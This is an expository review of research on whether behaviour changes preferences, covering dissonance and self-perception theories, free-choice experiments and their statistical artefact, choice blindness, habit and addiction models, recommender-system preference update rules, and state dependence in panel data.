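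Experimenters have struggled to separate Bem's theory from Festinger's. In the early 1970s two teams asked people to argue against their own opinion, and drew some participants' attention to that opinion. Both teams assumed that if dissonance was responsible for attitude change, this would increase the change by sharpening the conflict between opinion and behaviour. If self-perception was responsible, it would reduce the change by strengthening the inner cue. One team's results favoured self-perception and the other's favoured dissonance. Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, argued that each theory could just as easily yield the opposite prediction. An opinion that is fresh in the mind may resist change, so dissonance could change it less. In self-perception theory, an act against a known opinion can be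 especially informative. For example, if a priest who has long opposed legal abortion joins a demonstration in favour of it, an observer may infer that he now strongly supports it. Greenwald concluded that opinion ratings could not decide between the theories, although he thought physiological measures might provide a real test of dissonance theory.

Vaidis and colleagues asked students about their feelings, and those who argued for the unpopular policy reported more discomfort and conflict than those who wrote about other policies. The team takes this as evidence against Bem, whose theory involves neither. But discomfort could accompany the writing without causing the change of opinion. Among students who had been free to refuse, the more uncomfortable ones liked the policy less afterwards, and adjusting for discomfort did not shrink the difference between the groups. A defender of Festinger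 could reply that students were asked about discomfort after giving their opinion, so those who had changed their minds had less of it left to report.

### Re-evaluating while deciding

Festinger and Bem hold that preferences change after the act. In *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, Lee and Daunizeau argue that at least some of the change happens earlier, while people are still deciding. They used a free-choice experiment, in which people rate items, choose one from each pair of similarly rated items, and then rate everything again. The gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected items usually grows, which psychologists call spreading. Some spreading would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are noisy. Lee and Daunizeau propose that people who are unsure how much they like two snacks think harder about them, notice things they had overlooked,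 and choose once one snack seems clearly enough better.

If so, spreading should be greatest when people were unsure of their ratings beforehand and confident in their choice. Lee and Daunizeau argue that dissonance would produce the opposite pattern, since people should feel most uneasy after a choice they doubt, or a choice between two snacks they were certain they liked equally. Among 65 people who rated sweet snacks, chose and rated again, spreading rose with confidence in the choice and fell with certainty beforehand. Another 58 people gave both ratings before choosing, so their choices could not have affected the ratings. The link with confidence was weaker in this group, but the difference was only just significant. The link with certainty did not differ significantly between the groups, so noise may explain much of it. Lee and Daunizeau acknowledge that nobody had previously derived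 the opposite pattern from dissonance theory.

Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, looked for the change while it was happening. Some of their participants rated both snacks on sliders just before clicking on the one they preferred. The gap between the two ratings had already grown by an average of 4.0 points out of 100 since the first ratings, but only 2.1 points of this growth remained in the final ratings shortly afterwards. In another group, the snack with the higher slider counted as the choice, and the figures were 6.5 and 2.2. In that group, though, a random slip of the slider would also have looked like spreading. The experiment shows that the change came before participants reported a choice, and that about half of it soon disappeared. It does not prove that the change came before the decision, because people might have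 made up their minds before touching the sliders.

On this account, choosing a snack is not what makes people like it more. Thinking about the options changes the preference, which then produces the choice:

deliberation → preference → behaviour

Autoplay lets Dana keep watching without deliberating, so this mechanism should hardly affect her. Lee and Daunizeau accept that dissonance may change preferences further after the choice.

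### Familiarity

In *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1965), Robert Zajonc proposed that repeatedly encountering something is enough to make people like it more. By "mere" exposure he meant only that the person can perceive the thing. They need not choose it, use it or get any reward from it. Some of his evidence came from word counts, and in those reported in the journal version, "better" is five times as common as "worse". This could mean that frequent words become pleasant, or that people prefer talking about pleasant things. Zajonc therefore also varied how often people saw nonsense words and symbols, which had no earlier meaning that could explain a difference in liking.

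*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment closer to advertising, in which people saw pictures of invented products in various proportions. Each extra exposure raised a shape's attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. *The Psychologist* reported on a study that found no such effect for faces, although participants may have been reluctant to say they disliked someone's face.

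Liking often rises and then falls over many repetitions. A drop after the fiftieth showing is therefore compatible with Zajonc's idea, but it would count against the idea if liking didn't rise over the first few showings of something new and neutral. Exposure requires no action, so it is one way previews could change what Omar wants even if he never watches the clips.

### Habit and addiction

Someone who repeats an action in the same setting may start to do it automatically when the setting recurs. Psychologists test for this by making the outcome less attractive and seeing whether people carry on. By this test, Dana has a habit if, after the clips have become dull, she still opens the app whenever she sits down on the sofa.

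Economists usually represent habit with a *habit stock*, a running total of past behaviour that fades over time. Suppose Omar's stock S loses a fifth of its value each week and gains the hours B that he watches:

S(t+1) = 0.8S(t) + B(t)

If Omar watches five hours every week, the stock S settles at 25. One extra hour adds 1 to the stock the following week, and about half of that remains three weeks later. In many models, enjoyment depends on how far behaviour exceeds some fraction of the stock, for example B − 0.1S. Omar then gets as much enjoyment from five hours as a newcomer (S = 0) gets from two and a half. But if each additional hour is worth less than the one before, another hour is worth more to Omar than to a newcomer watching the same amount, so habit can make him want to watch more even though he enjoys it less.

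Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy built their 1988 theory of rational addiction on such a stock. Their consumers know that using a drug today will raise the stock, and that a higher stock will make them worse off later and make them want the drug more. Knowing this, they choose the plan that gives them the most utility over their lifetime. A person is addicted, in this theory, if consuming more now leads them to consume more later, which is more likely for people who care little about the future. The theory implies that smokers will cut down when they learn that cigarettes will cost more next year. Smokers who follow habit without looking ahead would wait until the price went up. If smokers didn't react to a believable announcement of a price rise, that would be evidence against Becker and Murphy's theory but not against habit in general.

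### Fixed tastes and consumption capital

George Stigler and Becker had gone further in 1977, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed that economists treat tastes as the same for everyone and unchanging over time. In their account, people value what they produce with goods, time and skill, such as the appreciation of music, rather than the goods themselves. Listening builds up "consumption capital", the knowledge and experience that make a later hour of listening produce more appreciation. The same appreciation then takes less time and money, so the listener goes to more concerts without any change in taste. With heroin, they argued, use wears the capital away, so the user needs more of the drug to get the same euphoria.

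We cannot tell from choices alone whether this description is right, because a model with changing tastes and a model with changing capital predict the same behaviour if they contain the same equations. Stigler and Becker argued on methodological grounds that an economist who can invoke a new taste whenever behaviour changes can explain anything. But so can an economist who invokes unobserved capital, unless they specify in advance what builds it and how quickly it wears away.

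The choice of description matters more for welfare. With fixed tastes, a single utility function can rank Omar's life with the app against his life without it, but if his tastes have changed, the old and new ones may rank the two lives differently.

Stigler and Becker do not rule out that behaviour can change preferences. Someone who comes to rank a concert above a quiet evening has changed their preference, even if their underlying taste for musical appreciation has stayed the same. Consumption capital is one explanation of the change. It fits the music example better than the $1 students, who gained no obvious skill that would make the peg task more enjoyable.

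### Satiation and adaptation

Doing something can also make people want less of it. After an hour of pranks, Dana may be tired of them and want something else. This is *satiation*, and her appetite should return after a break. In *hedonic adaptation*, pleasure tends to drift back towards a baseline after a change. In one example from Curmei and colleagues, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points out of 100 in three days. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it, which looks more like satiation.

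Neither finding necessarily involves a changed preference. If Dana's pleasure in every kind of clip fades equally, she will rank them as before. If only her pleasure in pranks fades, her ranking will change, but perhaps just for the evening. The company would have to ask her again after a break to distinguish satiation from a lasting dislike.

### Update rules

Curmei and colleagues turned three of these psychological effects into rules for a recommender system. In their model, a list of numbers p represents a user's preferences and another list v describes the item that the system shows. The expected rating is the product of the two lists, multiplied entry by entry and summed. The rule for mere exposure is

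p(t+1) = p(t) + g[v(t) − p(t)]

where g is between 0 and 1. Suppose Dana's preferences are 0.8 for cooking and 0.2 for pranks, a pure prank clip is (0, 1), and g is 0.1. After one clip she is at 0.72 and 0.28. After five she is at 0.47 and 0.53, so she now likes pranks better, whatever she thought of the clips. The rule also makes her like cooking less, though nothing in Zajonc's hypothesis requires this. And it treats seeing a clip and watching it as the same thing, a simplification that Curmei and colleagues acknowledge.

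Their next rule comes from operant conditioning, the tendency of people and animals to repeat actions that bring rewards. It depends on surprise, s, which is positive when a clip is better than the user's recent average and negative when it is worse:

p(t+1) = p(t) + g|s(t)|[sign(s(t)) × v(t) − p(t)]

s(t) = arctan(rating − discounted average of past ratings)

The published formula subtracts the rating from the average, which would treat a disappointment as a pleasant surprise, so the version here follows Curmei and colleagues' verbal explanation instead. If Dana's recent average is 0.5, a prank clip that she rates at 0.2 disappoints her, and her liking for pranks falls to about 0.17, whereas under mere exposure the same clip increased it. Conditioning is a theory of behaviour, and Curmei and colleagues say that applying it to preferences is an added assumption.

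Hedonic adaptation pulls the user towards a fixed baseline b, whatever the system shows:

p(t+1) = p(t) + g[b − p(t)]

Omar's equation combines two of these ideas. It can be rewritten as P(t+1) = P(t) + 0.2[B(t) − P(t)] + 0.1[5 − P(t)], where the second term moves his preference towards what he did, as in mere exposure, and the third moves it towards his baseline of 5, as in adaptation.

In simulations, mere exposure shifted users' preferences until they matched an item that the system showed repeatedly. Conditioning made users swing between enthusiasm and boredom, because each clip they enjoyed raised the standard for the next. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such swings in the psychological literature and suggest that a flaw in their formula may be the cause. They did not fit any of the rules to data from real users.

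Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, give a rule in which choosing does the work. A person has an ideal point p in a space of attributes, and pays attention w(j) to attribute j. The appeal of option i, whose attributes are o(i, j), falls with its distance from the ideal:

a(i) = −k√(Σ w(j)[o(i, j) − p(j)]²)

The probability of choosing an option rises with its appeal. After each choice, the model adjusts p and w to make the same choice more likely next time. The ideal moves towards the chosen option and away from the rejected one, and moves further when the choice was improbable. Hornsby and Love simulated something like a choice between two beers with a similar taste and different branding. The simulated drinker began with no preference, happened to pick one kind more often at first, and came to prefer it strongly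 while paying more attention to the branding. The model also predicts a growing liking for similar items the person has never tried, which a rule that only adds value to the chosen item does not. In one of their experiments, people who picked a candidate for a trivial reason, such as liking cats, later shifted their political views towards that candidate's.

### Discovery, skill and craving

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed that people have stable preferences which they discover through practice. Their choices are erratic at first and become consistent with experience. On this view, trying olives several times can raise a person's evaluation of them because the person discovers a liking they already had. Two groups who start with different clips and later sample all of them should end up with similar tastes if they are discovering existing preferences. In Hornsby and Love's model,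 the first few choices can determine which preferences a person ends up with. A lasting difference between the groups would therefore favour the view that behaviour creates preferences, provided that both groups had sampled enough to learn what they enjoyed.

Gaining skill can look much the same. Once Omar is better at finding good clips, he may want more hours on the app, but he might have wanted as many at the start if a friend had picked the clips for him. In that case, his ranking of good and bad hours hasn't changed, only what he can get out of an hour. The company could check by giving newcomers the clips that experienced users find. If newcomers then want as much time as Omar does, skill is the more likely explanation.

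The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", a pull towards a reward that depends on dopamine, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. Rats with almost no dopamine will not seek food, yet they still show facial reactions of pleasure when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that addictive drugs can make wanting more sensitive for years while liking stays the same or declines. A person in this state may try hard to get a drug that they no longer enjoy and would rather not take. Like the urge that autoplay might give Dana, such a craving is not by itself a changed preference. Hours of use cannot distinguish a craving from a changed preference, so researchers would also need to ask people what they enjoy and how they rank their options.

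The table compares what the main mechanisms imply. The speeds are rough, because most of the experiments lasted an hour or less.

| Mechanism | Direction of change | Speed | Needs a free choice? | Should it fade when the behaviour stops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance reduction | Towards what the person did or said | Minutes | Disputed; Vaidis and colleagues found that freedom made no difference | Not necessarily, since the new opinion removes the conflict |
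| Self-perception | Towards what the person did | As soon as the person draws the inference | The person must not put the act down to circumstances | Perhaps, as the person forgets the act |
| Re-evaluation while deciding | Towards the option the person is about to choose | Seconds | Needs a real decision between options | Partly, and within the same session |
| Mere exposure | Up at first, often down after many repetitions | Builds over repeated exposures | No | The theory does not settle this |
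| Habit stock, including addiction | Towards more of the same, sometimes with less enjoyment | Days to months | No | Yes, as the stock runs down |
| Consumption capital | Usually towards more of the same | Months to years | No | Yes, but slowly if skills last |
| Satiation | Away from what the person has just had | Minutes to days | No | Yes, appetite returns |
| Hedonic adaptation | Pleasure returns to its baseline | Days to years | No | A break may restore the pleasure |

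## Does choosing something make people like it more, or only reveal that they did?

Dissonance reduction, self-perception and re-evaluation while deciding would each raise a person's opinion of whatever they choose. Psychologists have mostly looked for this effect with free-choice experiments like Lee and Daunizeau's, in which people rate items, choose between similarly rated ones and then rate them again. Jack Brehm introduced the design in 1956. The formula for spreading is:

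spreading = (second rating of chosen item − second rating of rejected item) − (first rating of chosen item − first rating of rejected item)

Suppose Dana rates some clips out of ten. She gives 7 to one about baking bread and 7 to one about sharpening knives, chooses the bread clip, and later rates it 8 and the knife clip 6. The spreading is (8 − 6) − (7 − 7) = 2.

For more than fifty years, researchers found positive spreading in adults, four-year-olds, capuchin monkeys and patients with amnesia. They also found more of it after hard choices than easy ones. This difference fits dissonance theory, because someone who gives up a nearly equal option has more to feel uneasy about. Most psychologists concluded that choosing changes preferences.

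### A choice reveals what a rating missed

Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spreading can appear even when nobody's preferences have changed. Ratings are imprecise, so a person who gives two items the same rating may still like one of them more, and their choice is evidence of which one. When they rate the items again, they will tend to give a higher rating to the one they already preferred, which is usually the one they chose.

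Dana is equally likely to rate the bread clip 7 or 8, and equally likely to rate the knife clip 6 or 7. When offered both, she picks the bread clip 80% of the time. These probabilities never change, so each clip's true value, meaning the average rating she would give it over many occasions, stays at 7.5 for the bread clip and 6.5 for the knife clip.

A quarter of the time, both clips will get a 7 in the first round. In the second round, the bread clip will average 7.5 and the knife clip 6.5, whichever one she chose in between. The average spreading is therefore +1 if she chose the bread clip and −1 if she chose the knife clip. Across both choices, it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. An experimenter who expected zero from someone whose preferences hadn't changed would wrongly conclude that choosing had changed what Dana likes.

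Some experimenters, including Brehm, used a control group of people who rated everything twice but never chose between the two items. Before comparing the groups, they dropped participants who chose the item they had rated lower, about a quarter of participants on average. Chen and Risen use two imaginary participants, Jane and John, to explain why this is a problem. Both rank one item seventh and another ninth out of fifteen, but Jane chooses the seventh and John the ninth. John probably never had much of a preference for the seventh item, so he is more likely than Jane to reverse the order when he ranks the items again. The experimenter drops John but keeps people like him in the control group, because nobody there makes the choice that would identify them. The two groups' results can therefore differ even if everyone's preferences are stable.

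Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the whole procedure. Each simulated experiment had 80 items and ten artificial participants with fixed preferences, and the random error in their ratings was half as large as the variation in their true preferences. Over 10,000 repetitions, pairs with equal first ratings (hard choices) showed clear spreading, while pairs more than two points apart (easy choices) showed hardly any. The simulation included no dissonance, yet it produced the difference between hard and easy choices that psychologists had taken as a sign of dissonance.

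The simulation also reproduced a subtler pattern that dissonance theory predicts. When both items were attractive, most of the spreading came from a fall in the rejected item's rating, and when both were unattractive, most came from a rise in the chosen item's rating. Dissonance theory predicts this because turning down something good and accepting something bad are uncomfortable. In the simulation the cause is statistical. A high rating tends to include some error in the item's favour and a low rating some error against it, so the second ratings drift back towards the middle. For an attractive pair, this drift adds to the rejected item's fall and offsets most of the chosen item's rise.

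Comparing two versions of the experiment does not necessarily solve the problem. A researcher might find more spreading when the choice is important and attribute this to stronger dissonance. But if Dana takes more care over important choices and picks the bread clip 90% of the time, her average spreading rises from 0.6 to 0.8 with no dissonance. Measuring brain activity or automatic associations instead of ratings may not help either. Izuma and Murayama point out that these measures also reflect what people liked beforehand, so the same artefact can affect them.

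### Where the theorem fails

Chen and Risen claimed to have proved that spreading must be positive if ratings are right on average but contain some error, and people choose the option they prefer more than half the time. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that this theorem is false. In its counterexample, two items have first ratings that differ by two points, and the expected spreading is negative, as it is for Dana's clips.

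| First ratings (bread, knives) | How often | First gap | Average spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 1/4 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 7 and 6, or 8 and 7 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 and 6 | 1/4 | 2 | −0.6 |

In the last row, errors in the first ratings exaggerated the gap between the clips. The gap shrinks from 2 to an average of 1 in the second round, so the spreading is −1 when Dana chooses the bread clip and +1 when she chooses the knife clip. Chen and Risen wrongly assumed in their proof that the second gap would, on average, equal the first. Their appendix has another version of the theorem that allows for ratings drifting back towards the middle, but Alós-Ferrer and Shi found a counterexample to that too.

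Dana's average spreading over all three rows is zero. The artefact arises because experimenters select pairs with close ratings, and it is unavoidable for exact ties. Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved that expected spreading is positive for ties if ratings are right on average, choices favour the preferred item, equal ratings do not guarantee equal liking, and the errors in the ratings and the choice are independent. So they agree that the design is flawed and that no single experiment of this kind can show a change in preferences.

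They disagree about what to do with the old results. They argue that if decades of studies had measured only the artefact, many of those with unequal first ratings should have found negative spreading, but researchers almost always found positive spreading. In their simulations, which used a scale from 1 to 19, a gap of only two points between the first ratings was enough to make spreading negative.

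This argument is a weaker defence than it seems. Researchers interested in dissonance prefer close pairs because they make for hard choices, and the artefact is positive for such pairs. Whether a gap of one or two points counts as close depends on the scale and on how erratic the ratings are, which differ from study to study. Alós-Ferrer and Shi also acknowledge that researchers who found negative spreading may not have published it. Experiments that remove the artefact provide much better evidence.

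### Experiments without the artefact

Chen and Risen proposed a control group that rates the items twice and only then chooses. The choice still shows which item each person liked more, but it comes too late to have affected either rating. Any spreading in this group is therefore artefact, and the experimenter can subtract it from the spreading among people who chose between the two ratings. (Lee and Daunizeau used a group of this kind.)

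The control group did show spreading, which confirmed that the artefact occurs in real people. In the first of Chen and Risen's two experiments, people who chose after the first rating and before the second did not reliably show more spreading than the control group. In the second, which made the choice more important and meaningful, they did show more, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). A 2010 brain-imaging experiment by Izuma and colleagues also found extra spreading, and a matching pattern in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward.

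The control group's results also undermine well-known evidence that people can change a preference without remembering the choice behind it. That evidence came from patients with amnesia, who showed spreading after choices they could not remember making. People in the control group show spreading before they choose, so spreading in the patients is not enough to establish that choosing changed their preferences.

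Experimenters can also break the link between a choice and the person's existing preference by using a *blind choice*, in which people pick without knowing what they are picking. In a 2010 study, Sharot and colleagues told participants that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen for two milliseconds, and had them choose one. The screen actually showed strings of nonsense letters, so their choices could not reflect where they wanted to go. They still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they believed they had chosen. When a computer openly made the choice for them, their ratings did not change.

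This is strong evidence in principle, because the two conditions seem to have differed only in whether people felt they had chosen. But the effect was small. Izuma and Murayama note that this effect and the excess in the brain-imaging experiment are both significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. They are more critical of a blind-choice study with four-year-olds and monkeys. To check whether the children's preferences had changed, the experimenters gave them another blind choice, which cannot reveal a preference. They tested the monkeys with ten ordinary choices, during which the monkeys' preferences could have kept changing.

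In the *implicit choice* method, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues introduced in 2012, people never choose between the two items of interest. Suppose Dana gives the bread and knife clips the same rating. The experimenter pairs the bread clip with one Dana rated lower and the knife clip with one she rated higher, so that she will probably choose the bread clip and reject the knife clip. Izuma and Murayama object that the main analysis dropped cases in which people chose unexpectedly, which reintroduces selection. A second analysis, which kept everyone and classified each item by the choice the experimenter had expected, also found a change in ratings. Because this classification is wrong whenever someone chose unexpectedly, the second analysis cannot show how large the effect of choosing is.

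### Defending a choice one never made

In experiments described in *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011), participants looked at pairs of photographs of faces, pointed to the one they found more attractive, and then explained why. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had just turned down. Most did not notice, and many justified the choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the new face had. One participant praised a woman's earrings, although the woman they had chosen wore none. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. In a supermarket, shoppers who tasted two jams or smelled two teas detected no more than a third of such swaps.

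The researchers later showed participants the same pairs of faces and had them choose again. Participants picked their original choice 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56% of the time after a swap. Because the experimenter decides which trials include a swap, an existing preference for the other face cannot explain the difference. The study also measures a second choice rather than a rating.

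The effect is large, but the swap changes several things at once. People look at the new face for longer, think up reasons for liking it, and say those reasons aloud to another person. Any of these could make them find the face more attractive even if they didn't believe they had chosen it. Some may also remember which face they defended and pick it again to be consistent. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could show some participants a face they had not chosen, tell them so, and ask them to argue for it.

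### Putting the studies together

Izuma and Murayama combined the results of four experiments that avoided the artefact and found an effect of d = 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.42. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies, most of them open to the artefact, had found d = 0.61.

*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) drew on far more evidence. It combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using versions of the free-choice experiment designed to avoid the artefact. The effect was d = 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.49. Several statistical methods, including a Bayesian one, supported the same conclusion, and the researchers found no evidence that publication bias explained it.

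This is the best reason to think that the free-choice effect is real. Chen and Risen's artefact cannot explain an effect in studies that truly exclude it, and the interval is far from zero. The size of the effect is less certain. The studies averaged about 51 participants, and tests for publication bias can miss it. Researchers also sometimes describe a method as free of the artefact when it isn't, as the main analysis of the implicit-choice study shows.

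An effect in these experiments also does not show that the act of choosing caused it. In the usual design, one group makes a choice after the first rating and before the second, which involves comparing the items, and the control group does not compare them in that time. Comparing may be enough to change the ratings, since in Lee and Holyoak's experiment they moved apart before participants reported a choice. Subtracting the control group's spreading removes the artefact but not any effect of comparing the items. Of the methods above, only blind choice also removes the comparison.

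There is little evidence about how long the change lasts. Sharot and colleagues measured people's preferences immediately after a choice and again three years later. They found that preferences initially changed significantly more than in the control group, but did not report a significant difference after three years. Moreover, the control group made its choices three years after the first session, and Izuma and Murayama doubt that those choices contained the same amount of error as choices made on the first day.

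### A test with real money

Economists have further reasons for doubt. The free-choice and choice-blindness experiments mostly involve options that participants know little about, such as a holiday destination described only by its name. Participants usually do not receive what they choose, and many of the experimenters deceive them. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, set out to test the effect of choosing without any of these features.

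The experiment used lotteries with two possible prizes. One target lottery gave a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. For some participants, the first choice was between the target and a copy that was obviously worse: either the chance of the higher prize was five percentage points lower or that prize was 20p smaller. For others, the copy was obviously better. Anyone who wanted more money would choose the target in the first case and reject it in the second, so a random draw in effect decided what people chose, and their choices gave no information about their taste for risk.

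Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery, which in this example paid £3.70 with a 38% chance and £1.70 otherwise. Neither was obviously better. There were eight targets, and each participant received the outcome of one of their 16 choices, selected at random. If choosing a lottery makes people like it more, participants who had chosen the targets earlier should have picked them more often in the second round.

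The 298 people who had chosen the targets picked them about as often as the 288 who had rejected them, an average of 6.05 times out of eight compared with 6.02 (p = 0.37). A separate group who had never seen the targets before picked them 6.06 times, so familiarity with a lottery made no difference either. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had registered their analysis in advance. They excluded 132 people who had picked an obviously worse lottery at least once, but including them did not change the result.

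For four of the eight targets, the second choice was so easy that between 86% and 98% of people picked the target, which left little room for an increase. The choices involving the other four were closer, with between 47% and 72% picking the target, but they showed no reliable effect either. An obviously worse copy might also make the target look good by comparison, whether or not anyone chose the target. To check this, the experimenters gave some participants a copy that was worse than both the target and the new lottery, and the result was the same. They had planned for 650 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. The actual sample was slightly smaller, and they could have missed an effect below that size.

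### A test of free choice with 4,898 students

Chen and Risen's objection does not apply to induced compliance, in which people argue against their own opinion, because experimenters assign people to conditions at random rather than sorting them by their choices. In the large test by Vaidis and colleagues, arguing for an unpopular policy changed students' opinions, but reminding them that they could refuse made no difference.

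After exclusions, the main comparison covered 3,822 students from 38 laboratories. The effect of the reminder was d = −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.04. That whole interval is far below the effect of 0.81 that an earlier meta-analysis found for induced compliance. It is also far below the 2.40 reported in the 1983 experiment on which the team based its design, which had ten people in each condition. Writing the essay, rather than writing about other policies, made students slightly less opposed to the policy (d = 0.26). But those who had argued for it still rated it only 2.6 out of 9 on average, so few can have wanted it.

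The team also avoided a mistake much like dropping John. Earlier researchers had usually discarded participants who refused to write the essay or argued for their own side instead. These are probably the people with the firmest opinions, and the least likely to change them. If more of them object when they are free to refuse, discarding them makes the free group look easier to persuade. In this study, 11% of the free group and 6% of the other group did not comply. Vaidis and colleagues kept them all in the main analysis, and found no effect of freedom with or without them.

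Three commentaries followed. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones argued that the students whom the experimenter simply told to begin still felt fairly free. They rated their freedom to refuse at 4.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.5 among those who had the reminder. If both groups felt free enough to experience dissonance, we would have no reason to expect a difference between them. Sleegers and other members of the team replied with a comparison of 61 earlier studies that had measured felt freedom. In nine of them, people in the low-freedom group had felt freer than the students told to begin, and the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory.

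Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the unpopular policy, those who felt freer became more favourable to it. Feeling free may not have caused the change, because a student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel pushed into writing the essay and be hard to persuade. Among students who wrote about other policies, the relationship was reversed, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

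Most of the laboratories ran the study during the pandemic, and Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that students may have blamed it for their discomfort and so felt no need to change their opinion. Sleegers replies that this should have prevented the effect of writing the essay too, but that is true only if dissonance caused the effect. If the students persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, the pandemic could have interfered with dissonance and left the persuasion intact.

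In the third commentary, Cyrus-Lai and colleagues side with the team. They point out that when a large replication fails, the results usually vary little between laboratories, and that the researchers' eminence does not predict whether they will succeed. The older studies are also weak evidence against the new one. The 104 earlier experiments that Sleegers and the team collected had a median of 13.5 people per condition, and nobody had registered an analysis in advance. A study with two conditions needs about 86 people in each to have a good chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology, and none of the 104 had that many.

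### What might explain the difference

The lottery result does not directly contradict the meta-analysis, because the lottery experiment removed things that may be essential to the effect. Choosing an obviously better lottery involves no sacrifice, so under dissonance theory people have no reason to re-evaluate anything. It also requires no deliberation, so Lee and Daunizeau's account predicts no change either. Alós-Ferrer and Granic recognise that the lottery choices involved no sacrifice, and leave open whether choices with real trade-offs change preferences.

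Self-perception theory should predict little effect here, because the circumstances fully explain the choice. A participant who picks a 32% chance of £4.70 over a 27% chance knows why, and that reason has no bearing on how the target compares with some third lottery. People who believe they have picked a holiday destination from a two-millisecond flash have no such explanation, and may well conclude that something about the place attracted them. Ariely and Norton's self-herding likewise requires people to overlook the real reason for what they did, which is hard when the reason is on the screen and the next choice comes within minutes. The lottery experiment does count against the broader claim that choosing a thing, for whatever reason, is enough to make people like it more.

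The kind of option may matter as well. Someone who knows only a destination's name can imagine either a good holiday or a bad one there, and having chosen it may make them more likely to imagine the good one. People choosing between lotteries knew exactly what each one offered, even in the close contests, where many were presumably near indifference. If this is the explanation, people must be unsure what the options are like, as well as torn between them, for choosing to affect their preferences. Most of what an app shows Dana is more like the holiday destinations, since she cannot know how much she will enjoy a clip before she watches it.

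A difference between ratings and choices is a less convincing explanation. Most free-choice studies measure what people say they like, and participants might raise their rating of something they chose just to appear consistent. This effect could disappear when money depends on the next decision. But participants in the face experiment changed their later choices as well as their ratings. No money was at stake in that experiment, so payment could still matter.

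The results of the essay and blind-choice experiments seem to conflict on whether feeling free to choose matters. Students changed their opinions equally whether or not the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse, while people's ratings of holiday destinations changed only when they thought that they, not the computer, had chosen. One possible reason is that students in both essay groups spent several minutes thinking of arguments, which could persuade them whether or not they felt free. People in the blind-choice experiment had no connection to a destination except the belief that they had chosen it. Also, the reminder only raised the students' sense of freedom, whereas the computer took the choice away entirely.

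An experiment that could settle the matter would need a choice with a real trade-off, well-defined options and money at stake, which is difficult to arrange. If the experimenter makes one option so good that nearly everybody takes it, the trade-off disappears. If the trade-off remains, people's own preferences decide what they choose, and Chen and Risen's problem returns. The implicit-choice method suggests a way round this. The experimenter could randomly pair a target lottery with a slightly stronger or slightly weaker rival, so that more people choose the target when the rival is weaker, and then compare the later preferences of everyone in the two groups, whatever they chose. Like autoplay in the coin-toss experiment, the rival would have to affect later preferences only through the choice. A strong rival might break this condition by making the target look poor even to people who never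 had to choose between them.

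## Does past behaviour change preferences outside the laboratory?

Most laboratory experimenters measure a preference within minutes or hours of the behaviour that might have changed it. Researchers who study shopping, exercise or politics can follow people for months or years, but they usually have less control over what those people do. They start from the familiar pattern that people who have done something before are more likely to do it again, for which Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, set out two explanations. In *true state dependence*, doing something changes how a person acts later, so an otherwise identical person who had not done it would act differently. In *spurious state dependence*, people differ in some lasting way that the analyst has not measured, and their past behaviour is only a sign of that difference.

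Suppose half of an app's users are keen and open it on 80% of evenings, the other half open it on 20%, and what users do one evening has no effect on the next. Of the people who opened it last night, four in five are keen users, so 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% will open it tonight. Of those who did not open it, only one in five is a keen user, and 32% will open it tonight. An analyst who could not tell the two groups apart might conclude that opening the app one evening more than doubles the chance of opening it the next.

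Now suppose that all users are alike and that opening the app does affect them. Each has a 68% chance of opening it if they opened it the evening before, and a 32% chance if they did not. In the long run, half of them open it on any given evening, and the data for any two consecutive evenings look the same as in the first case. With data from a third evening, the analyst can tell the two cases apart.

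| Last two evenings | Chance tonight if there are two kinds of user | Chance tonight if users are alike and last night matters |
|---|---|---|
| Opened on both | 76% | 68% |
| Missed the first, opened on the second | 50% | 68% |
| Opened on the first, missed the second | 50% | 32% |
| Missed both | 24% | 32% |

If there are two kinds of user, the order of the evenings makes no difference, because each evening is equally good evidence of which kind a person is. But the order matters a great deal if what someone did last night affects what they do tonight.

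Longer records cannot always show whether behaviour changed preferences, because people's inclinations can drift for reasons unrelated to what they do. If Dana works late shifts for a month, her viewing last night will predict tonight's viewing better than her viewing in the spring will, even if watching has no effect on her. Heckman found this kind of drift in data on married women's employment. After he allowed for it, past work still made women beyond their childbearing years more likely to work now, though the effect for younger women was weak. Cruder methods greatly overestimated this effect.

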